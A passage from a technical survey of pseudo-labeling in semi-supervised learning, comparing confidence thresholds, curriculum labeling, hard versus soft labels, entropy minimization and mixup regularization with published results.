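*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applies temperature scaling to every classifier before searching for confident mistakes, so that the mistakes it finds are systematic and not just a product of poor calibration.

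Repeated noisy passes can't reliably detect such errors either. UPS rejected some wrong labels that had confidence above 0.9, because the answers varied between passes. But all ten passes use the same network, trained on the same seed data. If that network has learned to treat long hair as a sign of a dog, it may give the same wrong answer every time, and the label will pass both tests.

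## Selecting pseudo-labels by threshold and curriculum

Designers have to use confidence scores despite these flaws because they usually have no other information about which pseudo-labels are wrong. Selection methods differ in how many pseudo-labels they admit, when they admit them, and how much weight they give each one.

### Using every label, but gradually

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, set no threshold. The network labeled every unlabeled image with its top class and recomputed these labels at each update. Lee limited the effect of early mistakes through the weight of the pseudo-labels. The loss was the average over the human-labeled images plus $\alpha(t)$ times the average over the pseudo-labeled ones, where $t$ counts epochs (passes through the training data):

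$$\alpha(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < 100 \\ 3\,\dfrac{t-100}{500} & 100 \le t < 600 \\ 3 & t \ge 600 \end{cases}$$

For the first 100 epochs, the network learned only from human labels. By epoch 350, the pseudo-labels as a group counted 1.5 times as much as the human labels, and from epoch 600 they counted three times as much. Lee warned that too high a weight disturbs learning even on the labeled images, while too low a weight wastes the unlabeled ones. Lee also increased the weight slowly to keep training from settling early on a poor solution.

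On handwritten digits, this lowered the error rate from 21.9% to 16.2% with 100 human labels and from 3.7% to 2.8% with 3,000. The network trained on 100 labels misclassified about one digit in five, so many of its first pseudo-labels must have been wrong, yet using all of them helped. Lee relied on the cluster assumption, which probably suits digits well. Lee also chose some settings using another 1,000 labeled digits, ten times as many as in the smallest training set.

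A weakness of the schedule is that it raises the weight after a fixed number of epochs, even if the pseudo-labels have not improved.

### FixMatch

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, let the network's confidence decide when each image starts to count. At every update, the program takes a batch of labeled images and seven times as many unlabeled ones, and treats each unlabeled image as follows:

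1. Alter the image lightly, by shifting it up to 12.5% and flipping it half of the time, and compute the network's probabilities for this copy.
2. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, use that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise, skip the image for this update.
3. Alter the original image heavily, for example by rotating it, changing its colors and blanking out a square.
4. Train the network to give the pseudo-label as its answer for the heavily altered copy.

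For $n$ unlabeled images, the loss is

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\max q_b \ge \tau]\,\bigl(-\log p_b(\hat{y}_b)\bigr).$$

Here $q_b$ holds the probabilities for the lightly altered copy, $\hat{y}_b$ is the top class among them, and $p_b(\hat{y}_b)$ is the probability of that class for the heavily altered copy. The bracketed term is 1 if the image passes the threshold $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. The program adds $\ell_u$ to the usual loss on the labeled images.

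The formula divides by all $n$ images, including the skipped ones. If only a tenth of the images pass the threshold, the pseudo-labels together get about a tenth of their full weight. That weight grows as the network becomes more confident, so Sohn and colleagues didn't need a schedule like Lee's.

FixMatch reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 41.9% to 5.1% with 250 labels and from 64.5% to 11.4% with 40. To see what the threshold contributed, Sohn and colleagues varied it on one set of 250 labels and measured the results at the end of training:

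| Threshold | Coverage (%) | Wrong labels among those kept (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0 | 6.4 | 6.40 |
| 0.50 | 100.0 | 5.4 | 5.87 |
| 0.75 | 99.8 | 5.4 | 5.09 |
| 0.85 | 99.3 | 4.3 | 5.12 |
| 0.90 | 99.2 | 3.9 | 4.90 |
| 0.95 | 98.1 | 3.5 | 4.84 |
| 0.97 | 96.4 | 2.3 | 5.00 |
| 0.99 | 92.1 | 2.1 | 5.05 |

Sohn and colleagues concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. The two lowest thresholds give clearly worse results, but from 0.75 upward the test errors differ by less than 0.3 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.33 points between different sets of 250 labels. The table also gives little evidence of how much low coverage hurts accuracy, because even the strictest threshold eventually admitted 92% of the pool.

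FixMatch succeeded mainly because of its heavy image alterations, not its threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, which excluded nothing by the end of training, its error was still only 6.4%, compared with 49.8% for plain pseudo-labeling with 250 labels. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy alterations with light ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Without heavy alterations, the network trains on nearly the same image it has just labeled.

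The choice of which images were human-labeled also mattered far more than the exact threshold. With a single labeled image per class, median accuracy was 78% when the ten images were highly typical of their classes and 10% when they were outliers.

### What a lower threshold adds

A lower threshold keeps more pseudo-labels but also lets in more errors. Suppose that a high threshold keeps 6,000 labels from a pool of 10,000, of which 180 (3%) are wrong, and a low one keeps 9,000, of which 1,080 (12%) are wrong. The low threshold keeps all the labels that the high one does, so the designer is deciding whether to add the other 3,000, of which 900 (30%) are wrong.

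These labels may still help the student if the 900 errors are scattered, because the other 2,100 are correct, but not if the errors are systematic. To check, the designer could have people label 100 random images from between the two thresholds, which would reveal about 30 errors, and look at what those errors have in common.

In the FixMatch experiment, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 raised coverage by about 6% of the pool. Test error didn't rise, even though a rough comparison of the two runs suggests that about a quarter of the added labels were wrong.

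### Thresholds that adapt

A fixed threshold of 0.95 excludes most of the pool early in training and can exclude difficult classes for much longer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, gave each class its own threshold, which is lower for classes the network seems to have learned less well. They estimate this from the number of unlabeled images, $\sigma_c$, that the network has assigned to class $c$ with a confidence above 0.95:

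$$\beta_c = \frac{\sigma_c}{\max\{\max_k \sigma_k,\; N-\sum_k \sigma_k\}}, \qquad \tau_c = 0.95\,\frac{\beta_c}{2-\beta_c}$$

$N$ is the size of the pool, so the second term in the denominator is the number of images that have not yet passed 0.95. Suppose most of the pool has passed, including 4,000 images in the largest class, "dog", and 2,000 in "cat". The threshold for dogs is then 0.95. For cats, $\beta_c$ is 0.5, which gives a threshold of 0.32. At the start of training, hardly any image has passed, so every threshold is close to zero and the network trains on nearly all its pseudo-labels. This is the reverse of Lee's cautious start. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping every threshold at or above 0.5 improved results slightly.

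FlexMatch improved on FixMatch most when labels were scarce. On CIFAR-100, it cut the error rate from 46.4% to 39.9% with 400 labels, but only from 22.2% to 21.9% with 10,000. It also learned faster. After 200,000 updates on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, FlexMatch had reached 94% accuracy, while FixMatch had reached 56% and was still doing poorly on half of the classes. The error rates come from the best checkpoint in each training run, but FlexMatch kept its advantage on most tasks when Zhang and colleagues used the last 20 checkpoints instead.

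On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, FlexMatch had an error of 6.7% with 1,000 labels, compared with 2.0% for FixMatch. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because some digits are less common in the pool. If a class has a third as many images as the largest one, its threshold can't rise above 0.19 even after the network recognizes every image in the class, so wrong labels keep entering the training data. FlexMatch's count of confident predictions measures how well a class has been learned only when the classes are about equally common, and rare classes need other remedies.

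Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, made the threshold depend on the network's average confidence. They explain why with a simple model. Each input is a single number $x$, drawn from one of two normal distributions, and the boundary between the classes lies halfway between their centers. With the boundary at zero, the classifier gives the positive class a probability of

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta x}},$$

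where $\beta$ now measures how sharply confidence rises away from the boundary. A threshold $\tau$ keeps the points for which $|x|$ is greater than $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$. If the centers are at $-1$ and $1$ and both standard deviations are 1, a threshold of 0.95 has these effects:

| $\beta$ | Coverage | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (underconfident) | 2.6% | 0.15% |
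| 2 (calibrated) | 33% | 2.1% |
| 4 (overconfident) | 65% | 6.4% |

The boundary is the same in all three rows, so the classifier's confidence has changed but its accuracy hasn't. A fixed threshold is therefore very strict early in training and becomes lenient as self-training raises confidence.

FreeMatch starts with a threshold of 1 divided by the number of classes, which admits every pseudo-label, and then sets the threshold to a running average of the network's confidence on unlabeled images. For each class, it multiplies this threshold by the class's average predicted probability divided by the highest such average among all classes. If average confidence is 0.80, the class's average probability is 0.12, and the highest is 0.15, the threshold for that class is $0.80 \times 0.12/0.15 = 0.64$.

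Compared with FlexMatch, FreeMatch lowered the error by 5.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with one label per class, and by 1.3 points on ImageNet with 100 labels per class. Part of the gain may come from an added penalty that encourages the network to use all the classes. The moving threshold counteracts a general rise in confidence, but it can't filter out errors that the network makes with above-average confidence. Wang and colleagues justify using confidence to track learning by referring to well-calibrated models, but self-trained networks often aren't well calibrated.

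*SoftMatch* (2023) replaces the cut-off with weights. Labels with below-average confidence stay in training but count for less. Early on, when the network is unsure of most labels, the average weight is at least half the maximum. If the 3,000 doubtful labels in the invented example each get a weight of 0.3, they count as 630 correct labels and 270 wrong ones. Wrong labels then make up 6.5% of the total weight, which is between the 3% and 12% that the two thresholds produce. However, lower weights help little when every label in a group of images is wrong.

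Newer results allow a comparison of the three threshold rules under the same conditions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, ran them with pretrained networks on CIFAR-100, on STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes) and on TissueMNIST (microscope images of tissue):

| Error rate (%) | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
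| CIFAR-100, 100 labels | 53.2 | 42.7 | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 200 labels | 31.6 | 27.1 | 21.4 |
| STL-10, 40 labels | 18.8 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| STL-10, 100 labels | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| TissueMNIST, 100 labels | 55.1 | 57.8 | 57.4 |
| TissueMNIST, 200 labels | 53.2 | 54.5 | 53.8 |

The adaptive thresholds helped a great deal on CIFAR-100, where each class had only one or two labeled examples. In the last three rows, the fixed threshold was slightly better, but the difference was within the variation between runs. The choice of threshold still matters after pretraining, but neither adaptive rule reliably improves results on every task.

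### Curriculum labeling and fresh starts

Curriculum labeling, a method from 2020, selects a share of the pool instead of setting a confidence threshold. With steps of 20%, it works like this:

1. Train a network on the seed data and label the pool.
2. Keep the most confident 20% of the labels.
3. Discard the network's weights and train a new network from scratch on the seed data and the selected labels.
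4. Relabel the whole pool with the new network, keep the most confident 40%, and start again from scratch. Continue with 60%, 80% and finally 100%.

Since only the ranking matters, a general rise in confidence doesn't increase the number of labels selected. The designer sets the coverage directly but doesn't control accuracy, and the last round uses even the most doubtful labels. The method relies on better networks having corrected many of those labels by then. *Revisiting Self-Training with Regularized Pseudo-Labeling for Tabular Data* (2023) reports that selection by rank also works well on tabular data, where researchers had usually used fixed thresholds.

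The fresh start addresses confirmation bias more directly. A network that keeps its old weights has already fitted the wrong labels from earlier rounds, and removing those labels from the training set doesn't remove their effect on the weights. A new network learns only from the current labels. It can still inherit errors from the previous network, but it doesn't begin with high confidence in them. Rizve and colleagues' uncertainty-based method also trains a new network in every round.

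Curriculum Labeling attributes its results to gradually adding more pseudo-labels and restarting the network each round, and argues that these steps prevent concept drift. The method reached 94.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and 68.9% on ImageNet with a tenth of the labels. FixMatch did somewhat better on both, with 95.7% and 71.5%, and doesn't require training a new network for each round. Restarting is therefore one way to limit the damage from old errors, but good results are possible without it.

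### Do confident labels teach anything?

Strict selection may protect a network from its errors by giving it almost nothing to learn. If the network already gives a class a probability of 0.97, the loss on that label is only 0.03, so training on it changes the network very little.

In *Re-distributing Biased Pseudo Labels for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021), a network that labels every pixel of an image relabeled its training images for a new round. The loss started very low because the network had already fitted those labels. Accepting a larger share of the labels raised the initial loss only slightly. Altering the images more strongly made the easy examples hard again without affecting the quality of their labels. FixMatch uses heavily altered copies of images for the same purpose.

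In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026) tested what confident labels contribute without such alterations, using the task of sorting photographs of the sky into seven types. They trained a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained network and used it to label the rest of the 10,000 training images, with a confidence threshold of 0.95. They then continued training on the human labels and the accepted pseudo-labels. A control classifier started from the same point and received the same number of updates, but only on the human labels.

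| Human labels | Coverage (%) | Accuracy of accepted labels (%) | Test accuracy compared with the control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.5 | 94.6 | −0.33 |
| 299 | 43.9 | 97.4 | −0.65 |
| 500 | 53.9 | 96.6 | −0.36 |
| 1,000 | 57.9 | 97.6 | 0.00 |
| 2,001 | 63.1 | 97.3 | +0.12 |
| 3,999 | 66.6 | 97.7 | −0.18 |

Thousands of mostly correct pseudo-labels brought no consistent gain. With 100 labels, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.6% after the pseudo-labels were added, but the control reached 65.0% just by training longer.

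The threshold selected images that the classifier could already handle. Clear skies, which the classifier already recognized almost perfectly, were overrepresented among the accepted labels at every seed size. Mixed skies, its weakest category, were underrepresented. Bou Dagher and colleagues conclude that the main problem was a lack of new information, not wrong labels. However, their setup was unfavorable for pseudo-labeling. They left the images unaltered, continued from the old classifier's weights, and never updated the pretrained network, so the results don't show that FixMatch or curriculum labeling would fail on the same photographs.

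Halfway through a FixMatch run on CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues compared the images that the threshold accepted with those it rejected. They divided each image's distance from the center of its true class by its distance from the nearest other class center. A ratio of 1 puts the image roughly on the boundary between two classes. The median was 0.43 for accepted images and 0.99 for rejected ones, so the threshold was removing the examples that could have helped the network learn the boundary.

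Simply admitting more images near the boundaries didn't help. When Jiang and colleagues lowered FlexMatch's upper threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, accuracy on a fixed set of these images rose only from 33.3% to 34.2%, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The original network had mislabeled two-thirds of the set, far more than the 30% in the invented example.

Their method, BRC, is designed to correct rejected labels before using them. A small second network generates a new soft label for each rejected image and predicts whether training on it will help. To train this second network, BRC makes a trial update with the new labels and checks whether the loss falls on the human-labeled images and on the main network's most confident pseudo-labels. Only the new labels with the highest scores enter the main network's training.

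BRC lowered the average error in all 30 combinations of task and base method, by 1.5 points on average. Added to FlexMatch, it raised accuracy on the images near the boundaries from 33.3% to 46.1%. Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using CIFAR-100 with 100 labels:

| Error rate (%) | FreeMatch | RegMixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Without BRC | 38.1 | 39.6 |
| Full BRC | 34.9 | 38.0 |
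| Random choice of rejected images, labels corrected | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Chosen images, original labels | 38.3 | 44.5 |

RegMixMatch, a recent method, also uses a confidence threshold. Reusing rejected images with their original labels gave worse results than leaving them out, although the difference was tiny for FreeMatch. Individual comparisons are uncertain because error rates varied by several points between runs.

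These results partly answer the objection to confident labels. Images near the boundary can teach a network a lot, but only if their labels are improved first. BRC bases its corrections partly on the main network's confident pseudo-labels, and with 100 human labels for 100 classes, it has little else to check them against. If the main network confidently labels long-haired cats as dogs, the second network may learn to relabel uncertain images of such cats as dogs too.

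## Hard, soft and sharpened pseudo-labels

After choosing which answers to keep, a designer has to choose how to record them. In the earlier example, the classifier gave a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat". A hard label keeps only the top class, "dog". A soft label keeps both probabilities. A sharpened label moves the probabilities part of the way towards the top class, for example to 0.69 and 0.31. Soft labels may reduce confirmation bias because they preserve the classifier's uncertainty, but how much they help depends a great deal on which model produces them.

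### How strongly each label pushes

The classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores to probabilities $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the label gives class $k$ a probability of $q_k$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_k q_k z_k.$$

The second form follows because the $q_k$ add up to 1. Differentiating with respect to one score gives the prediction minus the label:

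$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

Training moves each score against this gradient, so it raises the score of any class whose probability is higher in the label than in the prediction.

A soft label copied from the current prediction has $q_k = p_k$ for every class, so the gradient is zero and the photograph has no effect on the classifier. With the hard label "dog", the gradient is $-0.4$ for "dog" and $0.4$ for "cat", so training makes the classifier more confident in "dog", whether or not the animal is a dog.

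The push is zero only while the label and the prediction are identical. They differ when the network sees an altered copy of the image, when its weights change, or when the label draws on extra evidence. In Merialdo's tagger, re-estimation computed each soft label from the whole sentence, so training on its own labels changed the tagger, mostly for the worse.

Sharpening raises each probability to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

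$$\text{Sharpen}(p,T)_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the label stays soft, and as $T$ approaches 0 it becomes hard. Sharpening is the same operation as temperature scaling, but it uses $T$ below 1, which raises confidence.

With two classes and $T=0.5$, sharpening squares the odds. The cat photograph starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 in favor of "dog". If the classifier fits each sharpened label exactly and its new prediction is sharpened to make the next label, the odds rise to 2.25, 5.06 and 25.6 over three rounds. The probability of "dog" goes from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96, which passes a threshold of 0.95. A photograph of a real dog that starts at 0.60 follows the same path. Sharpening never changes which class is most probable, so a correction has to come from other images or from altered copies of the same one.

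### Entropy minimization

Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, put the same pressure directly into the loss. The entropy of a prediction, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures its uncertainty. With two classes it is 0.69 when both have a probability of 0.5, and zero when one has a probability of 1. Their method minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{labeled}} -\log p_y \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unlabeled}} H(p),$$

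where $p_y$ is the probability of the human label and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pressure. They describe self-training as the case $\lambda = 1$ and expect smaller values to give better control over the unlabeled data.

Entropy is the cross-entropy between a prediction and itself. A program that trains on soft labels treats the label as a constant, which is why the gradient is zero. If the label could change along with the prediction, the gradient would favor confidence. The table compares the resulting push on the difference between two classes' scores, always towards the class that is already ahead:

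| Confidence | Soft label | Sharpened label, $T=0.5$ | Entropy penalty, $\lambda=1$ | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

According to Kage and colleagues, most pseudo-labeling methods use hard labels to encourage low entropy, and Lee argued that training on hard labels is equivalent to minimizing entropy directly. Both make the classifier's predictions more confident, but only hard labels have a strong effect when the classifier gives the classes nearly equal probabilities.

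Grandvalet and Bengio justify the penalty by assuming that the classes overlap little. In tests on two normally distributed classes with 50 features, the penalty lowered the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%. The average error was 10.4% when every example had its true label.

They also tested data in which the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster. They chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the labeled examples, which set it close to zero, so the classifier did about as well as one trained on the labeled data alone. The labeled examples showed that the assumption was wrong, which the entropy could not have shown.

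A network can also reach zero entropy by confidently giving every input the same answer. Arazo and colleagues therefore combined an entropy penalty with a second penalty for using the classes unevenly. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10 and a weight of 0.1 on the second penalty, raising the entropy weight from 0.1 to 2 increased the error from 22.9% to 84.0%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. When the second penalty had a weight of 0.8, raising the entropy weight from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced the error from 23.5% to 13.7%. A moderate entropy penalty therefore helped, provided that the second penalty was strong enough to keep all the classes in use.

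### Sharpening in MixMatch

Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *MixMatch*, combined sharpening with altered copies of each image:

1. Make two lightly altered copies of an unlabeled image and compute the network's probabilities for each.
2. Average the two sets of probabilities.
3. Sharpen the average with $T=0.5$.
4. Train the network to give the resulting label for both copies. The loss is the squared difference between label and prediction, which limits the effect of a badly wrong label.

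The method also blends images and their labels through mixup.

Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for one copy of an image and 0.4 for the other. The average is 0.65, and sharpening raises it to 0.78. Training then reduces the network's confidence on the first copy and pushes its answer for the second from "cat" towards "dog". Unlike a label made from a single prediction, the averaged label can change the network's answer, but this helps only if the animal is a dog.

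Berthelot and colleagues removed each step in turn on CIFAR-10:

| Error rate (%) | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full MixMatch | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Without averaging | 17.1 | 8.1 |
| Without sharpening | 27.8 | 10.6 |

Without sharpening, the two copies only have to agree, and agreement at 0.6 gives as low a loss as agreement at 0.99. Sharpening strengthens both right and wrong answers, so its large benefit here suggests that most of the answers it strengthened were right. Berthelot and colleagues did not include hard labels in the experiment, so it doesn't show that sharpened labels are better than hard ones.

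### Comparisons of hard and soft labels

Arazo and colleagues write that soft labels did better than hard ones in their work, but they give no figures for the comparison. Their soft labels also differ from a plain copy of the current prediction. The network updates them only at the end of each pass through the data, so they are often out of date, and the entropy penalty pushes each prediction towards a single class.

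*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports the opposite result. A classifier self-trains in stages to adapt to gradually changing data, such as rotating digits. Hard labels gave higher accuracy than soft labels on all three datasets. With soft labels, the classifier did only slightly better than one that never adapted, and reached 44.1% accuracy on the rotated digits. The paper's theory predicts this, because without sharpening and a penalty that keeps the model simple, training does not push the model to change.

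More recent work suggests that the difference between hard and soft labels is often small. In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) studied self-distillation, in which a model retrains on its own predictions for examples that already had labels. In one test, they randomly changed 40% of the labels on cat and dog photographs and trained the last layer of a pretrained network. With a medium-sized training set, retraining improved accuracy by about 5 points. Hard labels provided much of the gain, and soft labels added more as the training set shrank. They concluded that retraining helps mainly by removing label noise, and that the top class is usually enough to do this.

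Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) proved in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* that hard labels can have this effect in a two-class problem with randomly flipped labels. The classes must be far enough apart for the first model to correct many of the flipped labels. In their example, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.7% when the classes were far apart and had no effect when they were close together. But the original errors in both studies were random, and neither form of label removes the systematic errors that are more typical of self-training.

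In *Soft Self-labeling and Potts Relaxations for Weakly-Supervised Segmentation* (2025), Zhang and Boykov identify another problem with soft labels. They trained networks to label every pixel of an image when people had marked only about 3% of the pixels. A soft label of 0.5 and 0.5 means that the class is unknown, so it should have no influence. Cross-entropy instead pushes a confident prediction back towards 0.5. They replace it with a loss based on the probability that the label and the prediction name the same class:

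$$L = -\log \sum_k p_k q_k$$

A label of 0.5 and 0.5 produces no gradient under the new loss, because the sum is 0.5 whatever the network predicts. If the label equals the current prediction, the gradient is the same as for a label sharpened with $T=0.5$. The loss therefore ignores uninformative labels but still reinforces the network's errors. The soft-label method scored 71.1 on a measure of overlap with the true regions, compared with 69.6 for an earlier method with hard labels. The two methods also used different losses, so the gain may not come from the softness of the labels.

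### Collapse in speech recognition

The clearest failure of soft labels comes from speech recognition. Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR*, expected soft labels to improve a network that transcribes recordings and relabels them as it trains. For each short slice of sound, the network gives probabilities to the letters and to a "blank", which adds nothing to the transcript. They compared two kinds of label:

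- Hard: take the top symbol in each slice, merge repeats and delete blanks. Then train the network to produce the resulting transcript, regardless of exactly where each letter falls.
- Soft: keep all the probabilities and train the network to match them slice by slice.

The program drew its pseudo-labels from a store that it refreshed during training. With a small store, hard labels worked well, but soft labels made the network worse and worse. Soft labels became usable with a store ten times as large, in which the labels were older on average. The word error rates below are for the harder of two test sets:

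| Word error rate (%) | 100 hours of labeled speech | 10 hours of labeled speech |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled speech only | 18.1 | 58.4 |
| Hard labels, small store | 8.2 | not reported |
| Hard labels, large store | 9.2 | 19.3 |
| Soft labels, large store | 9.5 | training failed |
| Best mixture of soft and hard labels | 8.7 | 20.4 |

With the same large store and 100 hours of labeled speech, the two forms differed by less than the variation between runs. Hard labels also worked when they were fresher, which gave the best result.

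When soft-label training went wrong and Likhomanenko and colleagues let it continue, the network collapsed. In one run, it eventually labeled every slice of unlabeled speech as blank, so its transcripts were empty. The loss on the unlabeled recordings fell to zero because the labels and predictions were identical. The network had also nearly memorized the labeled recordings, getting only a few percent of their words wrong. Both training losses were therefore low, even though the network could no longer transcribe new speech.

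The gradient formula explains why the network kept predicting only blanks. Once its labels were also all blanks, the pseudo-labels produced no gradient. The formula doesn't explain why the network drifted toward blanks. Likhomanenko and colleagues suspect that hard labels prevent this drift because they train the network on whole transcripts, whereas soft labels treat each slice separately. Training was also stable with transcripts sampled at random from the network's probabilities, which supports this explanation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that soft labels would cause collapse in an ordinary image classifier, where hard and soft labels use the same loss.

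### Soft labels from an older or different model

Training with soft labels was stable when the labels came from a separate, fixed teacher. Likhomanenko and colleagues trained a teacher on the 100 labeled hours, used it once to label all the other recordings, and trained a new network from scratch. The word error rate on validation recordings fell from 18% to about 14%. A second round with the new network as teacher lowered it to about 13%, still well above the 8.0% reached with constantly updated hard labels. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) likewise found that labels from a fixed earlier version of a mathematical language model kept its training stable, though these were majority answers, not soft labels.

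These soft labels carry information because $p_k - q_k$ is no longer zero. If the student gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.3, training lowers the student's score for "dog". When the teacher is an older version of the same network, its labels mostly pull the student back toward earlier predictions, which slows any drift but also delays improvements. When the teacher is a different model, its labels can add information that the student never had. But if the student and teacher both give a long-haired cat a probability of 0.6 for "dog", the soft label doesn't correct the error.

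Soft labels also preserve differences in the teacher's confidence that hard labels discard. Suppose a student can't tell 100 photographs of cats apart, and the teacher, choosing between "cat" and "dog", gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for 40 of them and 0.45 for the other 60. The hard labels would be 40 "cat" and 60 "dog", so the student would learn "dog". The soft labels average 0.63 for "cat", so the student would learn "cat". But if the teacher gave "cat" a probability of 0.55 for 60 photographs and 0.1 for the other 40, the hard labels would favor "cat" and the soft labels would favor "dog". Soft labels help when the teacher's confident answers are more reliable than its doubtful ones.

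*Pool-Select-Refine for Allocation-Aware Generative Dataset Distillation* (2026) compared hard and soft labels for students trained on small sets of generated images. Soft labels did as well or better at every set size, so they are a sensible default when the teacher is fixed, reasonably well calibrated and different from the student.

Plain soft labels are a poor choice when a network labels data with its own latest weights, because they give it little training signal and don't stop it from drifting. Hard labels are safer if a threshold removes low-confidence predictions, which hard labels reinforce most strongly, and if the network trains on a heavily altered copy of the image, as in FixMatch. Sharpened labels reinforce uncertain predictions less strongly and may suit designers who want to use all the unlabeled data. For speech and other outputs made of many linked parts, the evidence favors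 hard labels for the complete output.

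## Mixup, true labels in every batch and other regularization

A designer can also use regularization, which constrains training in a way that makes wrong labels harder for the network to fit. Arazo and colleagues relied on it almost entirely, setting no confidence threshold and training on every pseudo-label. Adding mixup and requiring a minimum number of human-labeled images in every batch cut their error on CIFAR-10 with 500 labels from 52% to 14%.

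### How mixup works

Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced in *mixup*, trains a network on blends of two examples. For inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, the blend is

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

The program draws $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. At $\alpha = 1$ every value is equally likely. With a smaller $\alpha$, one image dominates most blends, while a larger $\alpha$ gives more even blends.

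Suppose mixup combines a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, using $\lambda = 0.7$. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the first and 100 in the second becomes 170, and the label becomes 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog". The cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network predicts exactly those probabilities. If it predicts "cat" with probability 0.99, the loss is 1.39. On the original cat photograph, the same prediction would have a loss of 0.01, and higher confidence would reduce it further.

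The model also becomes less confident on ordinary photographs because some blends look almost identical to them. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the dog is barely visible, but the label still gives it 5%.

*On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati et al., 2019) tested whether mixup improves calibration through its blended labels or through the extra variety of images. Blending the images but giving each blend the hard label of the nearer image removed the improvement. Calibration was best with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4, and larger values made networks underconfident.

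Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021) proved in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* that, for a simple linear classifier, mixup can also improve calibration after pseudo-labeling has damaged it. In their experiments with ordinary human labels, mixup improved calibration in large networks but could worsen it in small ones.

Blending also makes individual labels hard to memorize, since the network rarely trains on the same input twice. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. Without mixup, test error fell to 18.8%, then rose to 44.6% as the network memorized nearly all the random labels. With strong mixup ($\alpha = 32$), test error fell to 11.3% and ended at 12.7%, and the network's predictions still differed from 86% of the random labels.

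Those errors were scattered, however, and a teacher's errors can also be systematic. If a teacher has labeled every long-haired cat "dog", a blend of a long-haired cat and a real dog is labeled 100% "dog", so it provides no evidence against the mistake. Mixup can lower the network's confidence in such an error, but it can't provide the correct label.

### The complete method

Arazo and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks as follows:

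1. Train on the human-labeled images for ten epochs, then record the network's probabilities for each unlabeled image as its soft label.
2. Fill each batch of 100 with at least 16 human-labeled images, repeating them as often as necessary, and complete it with pseudo-labeled ones.
3. Blend the images in pairs and train on the blends.
4. At the end of each epoch, replace the soft labels with the network's latest predictions for the unblended images. Continue for 400 epochs.

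Without the minimum in step 2, each batch would contain about one labeled image, since only 500 of the 45,000 images are labeled. One image would correct little early in training, when many pseudo-labels are wrong. Raising the number to sixteen also increases the share of mixup blends that contain at least one human-labeled image from about 2% to 29%, if the program pairs images at random within the batch. Giving the labeled images more weight in the loss is an alternative, but Arazo and colleagues preferred many small corrections to a few large ones.

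The loss has two extra terms. One is the entropy penalty, which keeps soft labels from leaving the network permanently undecided. The other is the penalty for using the classes unevenly, which prevents one-class solutions:

$$R_A = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{C}\log\frac{1/C}{\bar{h}_c}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $\bar{h}_c$ is the average probability of class $c$ over the batch. With ten classes, $R_A$ is zero if every class has the same average probability, and 1.85 if one class has an average probability of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each. Using $R_A$ makes sense only if the classes are about equally common.

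Arazo and colleagues gave $R_A$ a weight of 0.8 and the entropy penalty a weight of 0.4.

### What each remedy contributed

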